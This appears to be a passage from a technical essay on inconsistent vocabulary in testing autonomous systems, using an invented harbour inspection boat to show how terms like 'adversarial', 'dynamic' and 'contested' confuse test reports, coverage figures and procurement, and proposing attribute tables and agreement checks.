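The lack of a common scheme also makes it hard to share test cases. Masters, Young and colleagues (2023) report in *A Practical Taxonomy of TAS-related Usecase Scenarios* that they looked for an open repository of use cases for research on trustworthy autonomous systems and could not find one. They began to build an online library, and then needed a taxonomy to organise it.

Even less of the shared vocabulary applies to software agents. The Department of Defense guidebook excludes business systems that do not act physically, and the IEEE ontology is for robots, so neither covers the port's booking agent. But Leahy and colleagues count high-frequency trading programs as autonomous systems, so their proposal to widen the ODD could extend to such an agent.

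### Meanings of "adversarial"

Engineers use "adversarial" in at least four senses, which lead to different tests of the harbour boat:

- A hostile actor is a person or machine that wants the task to fail. The port hires a skipper to obstruct the boat and lets him choose his methods.
- A perturbed input is sensor data that somebody has altered slightly in order to cause an error. A tester changes a camera image so that the software no longer recognises a buoy, though a person would hardly notice the difference.
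- A search for failures, like RAPT's, uses software to look for conditions in which the boat does badly, whether or not anyone hostile is involved.
- A worst-case assumption belongs to a calculation. The adversary of Auer and colleagues, who fixes a gambler's rewards in advance, is a way to obtain a guarantee that holds for any sequence of rewards.

The Department of Defense guidebook uses "adversarial" in more than one of these senses. Its section on vulnerabilities warns that small but clever "adversarial changes" to inputs can deceive machine-learning components. Its chapter on adversarial testing is mainly about simulated enemy forces, but the only further reading listed there is a 2018 paper by Tuncali and colleagues on generating tests in simulation. The only glossary entry containing the word is "generative adversarial network", a pair of programs in which one creates data and the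 other judges whether the data are valid. This fifth sense doesn't involve anyone opposing the system in use.

A good result in one sense may say little about the others. Perturbed inputs, for example, are much more damaging than random noise of the same size. Suppose a simple program decides whether an image contains a buoy by multiplying each of a million pixel values by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001 and adding up the results. If noise moves each value up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically shifts by

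0.01 × 0.001 × √1,000,000 = 0.01.

Someone who knows the weights can choose the direction of each change so that every one pushes the total the same way. It then shifts by

0.01 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 10,

which is a thousand times as much. Real vision software is more complicated than this, but the example explains how a camera system can withstand heavy static and still fail when somebody makes tiny, well-chosen changes.

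The boat could cope with those changes and still be unable to deal with a skipper who parks his launch across the channel, even if its camera identifies the launch perfectly. A test report could avoid the confusion by using plainer names, such as "opponent trials", "altered-input tests", "failure search" and "worst-case analysis".

### Two reports with the same description

In an invented case, two teams test the same model of inspection boat, and both describe the conditions as a "dynamic, contested environment".

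One team operates a patrol boat in an exposed estuary. The engineers call the environment dynamic because the waves keep moving the boat, and contested because many transmitters compete for the same radio frequencies. Nobody tries to stop the boat, and it completes 90 of 100 patrols.

The other team works in a sheltered basin with flat water and a clear radio signal. It hires a skipper to obstruct the boat and pays him for every patrol he spoils. The team calls the environment contested because of him, and dynamic because he changes his methods. The boat completes 40 of the first 50 patrols. Then the skipper notices that the boat always passes obstacles on the same side, and it completes only 14 of the last 50. Its total is 54 out of 100.

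This causes a problem when the port requires that the boat "shall complete 85% of patrols in a dynamic, contested environment". The port has its hostile skipper in mind, but the maker submits the estuary report, which gives 90%, and can reasonably claim to have met the requirement. If the dispute goes to court, each side can cite a published test report that uses the phrase the way that side does.

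The label "contested" also affects which tests people plan. A planner who takes it to mean waves and radio noise will book a signal generator and wait for a windy week, while one who takes it to mean an opponent will need a skipper, a fast launch, safety rules for close encounters and time for the skipper to learn. A library of test cases like the one Masters and colleagues set out to build would not separate the two meanings if contributors used the label for both, since a search for "contested" would return both kinds of scenario.

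Coverage figures also become misleading. The estuary team tests all nine combinations of three wave-height bands and three radio-noise levels, and reports 100% coverage. The basin team tests six of the eight combinations of four ways to obstruct the boat and two places to do it, and reports 75%. Someone who reads both reports might conclude that testers have covered nearly everything in a dynamic, contested environment.

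Describing both trials together requires nine possible values for the opponent, the eight combinations plus "no opponent". With the nine combinations of waves and noise, that makes 9 × 9 = 81 possible sets of conditions. The estuary team covered nine of them, all without an opponent, and the basin team covered six, all in flat water with a clear signal. Together they covered 15 of the 81, or about 19%. The untested conditions include the skipper blocking the boat in a heavy swell.

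Pooling the results makes matters worse because the combined figure looks more reliable. The boat completed 144 of 200 patrols, or 72%, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 65% to 78%, which is narrower than the interval for the basin trial alone. But the 72% describes a place where a skipper who is still learning turns up on exactly half the patrols, and only in flat water. The expected completion rate is far outside the interval both for a port like the estuary, with no opponent (about 90%), and for a port like the basin, where an opponent attends every patrol and already knows about the boat's habit (28% or less).

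The final mistake happens elsewhere. A second port, with rough water and a marina owner who has blocked survey boats before, wants to buy the same model. NASA's rule for reused components, that the earlier tests must have covered equivalent requirements and environments, would protect this port if somebody compared the conditions. A clerk who compares the wording finds "dynamic, contested environment" in the port's specification and in the estuary report, and approves the purchase. If the marina owner obstructs half of the patrols and is as effective as the hired skipper was at the end, the completion rate will be

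0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.28 = 59%.

Even this assumes that rough water doesn't make the owner's job easier. A third port, with a heavy swell and no enemies, might make the opposite error by reading the basin report and rejecting a boat that would have completed nine patrols in ten.

### The same trials in one table

The teams could have avoided these problems by reporting each attribute of the conditions separately. The rows on other decision-makers are based on the distinctions between what a person wants, can do, knows and can learn.

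| Attribute | Estuary trial | Basin trial |
|---|---|---|
| Wave height | 0.3 to 1.5 metres | Under 0.1 metres |
| Radio noise | Low to severe, from port equipment and ships | Low |
| Visibility and light | Clear, day | Clear, day |
| What can change while the boat decides | Waves, ferry positions | The skipper's course and speed |
| Trend during the trial | None found | Completed patrols fell from 40 in 50 to 14 in 50 |
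| Other decision-makers | Ferry captains | One hired skipper |
| Their goals | To keep to the timetable without a collision | To stop the boat completing its patrol |
| Their means | Large, slow ferries | One launch, up to 10 metres a second, no jamming equipment |
| Their knowledge | The rules of navigation | The boat's route and schedule, but not its software |
| Their ability to adapt | Give way when they meet the boat, same habits throughout | Sees the result of each patrol and can change method before the next, 100 attempts |
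| What the boat's software knew about them | Ferry timetable | Nothing, and it had no list of hostile vessels |
| Patrols completed | 90 of 100 | 54 of 100 |
| Not tested | Any opponent, fog, night | Waves, radio noise, other traffic, fog, night |

The words "dynamic" and "contested" no longer appear in the table. One row covers change during a decision and another covers change over the whole trial, two of the senses of "dynamic" that engineers mix up. "Contested" is no longer needed because the radio noise has its own row and the skipper has several.

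With these rows, the port can write two requirements instead of one. The boat might have to complete 85% of patrols in waves of up to 1.5 metres with severe radio noise, and 70% against a skipper who has one launch, knows the schedule and can make 100 attempts. The estuary trial supports the claim that the boat meets the first requirement. The basin trial is strong evidence that it fails the second, so the maker has to change how the boat passes obstacles, and the port will want a new trial afterwards. The second port can compare its marina owner with the hired skipper row by row. If the owner has two launches, the basin result is at best an overestimate of how well the boat would do.

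The table still depends on shared definitions. Oceanographers usually report significant wave height, which is the average height of the highest third of the waves, and a single wave can be nearly twice that. If the estuary team's 1.5 metres is a significant height, the boat has probably met waves approaching 3 metres, but if it is the maximum, the boat has met none above 1.5 metres. A buyer who guesses wrong could misjudge the highest waves the boat has met by a factor of two, even though wave height is the easiest row in the table.

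Unlike wave height, "ability to adapt" has no standard definition that the team can cite, so the table spells it out as the number of attempts, what the skipper sees between them and whether he can change his method. A report that only described him as "adaptive" would leave the reader to guess these details.

### One vocabulary or several with translations

The obvious solution is a single vocabulary for everyone. The European Defence Agency expects a common taxonomy to help defence planners, developers, regulators and users. A buyer would learn one set of terms, and a program could combine reports from different laboratories without anyone interpreting them first.

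Translating between vocabularies also takes work, and the work grows quickly as vocabularies are added. Six vocabularies, for cars, ships, aircraft, military systems, factory robots and software agents, would need 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 sets of correspondences to translate directly between every pair, and a change to one vocabulary would mean revising five of them. Translating through a common reference vocabulary would need only six sets, but people would first have to agree on the reference.

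Some translations between ODD formats lose information. IMO's ODD for ships includes component failures, while the usual ODD for cars does not. A translator can convert a ship's ODD to the car format by moving the failures to a separate description of the vehicle's state. But a car's ODD has no information about failures to enter in the ship format, and an empty entry could mean "allowed", "forbidden" or "nobody considered it". A good translation would mark the entry as unknown.

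There are stronger practical reasons for keeping several vocabularies. Some definitions are part of regulations, national standards or military policy, so testers can't change them by agreement. The vocabularies also serve different purposes. A list of 232 road attributes is more useful to a car maker than to a submarine designer, and Leahy and colleagues expect that even verification results will need different forms for developers, regulators, users and bystanders. A vocabulary general enough for all of them may end up with grades like "challenging", which are easy to share because they convey little detail.

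ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights* argues that a single taxonomy is unnecessary as long as the overlaps and differences between terms are clear. ASAM's OpenXOntology maps terms across standards in this way. These standards are closely related and written for the car industry, so mapping between them is easier than mapping between a road standard and a military manual would be.

An older terminology, which Huang published through NIST for the ALFUS working group, combines generic terms for unmanned vehicles in the air, on the ground and in water with extensions for one programme, the US Army's Future Combat Systems. The Army cancelled that programme in 2009, but the generic vocabulary outlasted it. Definitions tied to one customer can become useless when the customer's plans change, and keeping them separate from the general terms limits how much of the vocabulary is lost.

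It is probably best to keep the existing vocabularies for physical conditions, publish translations between them, and agree on common terms for other decision-makers. Road, sea and air engineers have spent years developing their terms for lanes, currents and airspace, and much of what those terms describe can be measured in metres or millimetres an hour. The road and robotics vocabularies have few established terms for a decision-maker's goals, means, knowledge and ability to adapt, so little would need replacing. Common terms would disrupt the military most, since "neutral" and "hostile" already have official meanings on its displays. A common scheme would therefore have to record affiliation in a separate entry.

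Anyone who proposes such terms can test them before adopting them. The port could write 50 short descriptions of encounters and ask two teams, working separately, to mark which ones fit a given description of test conditions. Suppose they agree on 40, or 80%. If each team accepts half of the encounters, they would agree on about 50% by chance. A standard measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

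(0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6,

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The estuary and basin teams would probably score close to 0 on "dynamic, contested environment", and much higher on the rows of the table. By going through the encounters on which the teams disagreed, the port could find out which definitions to rewrite.
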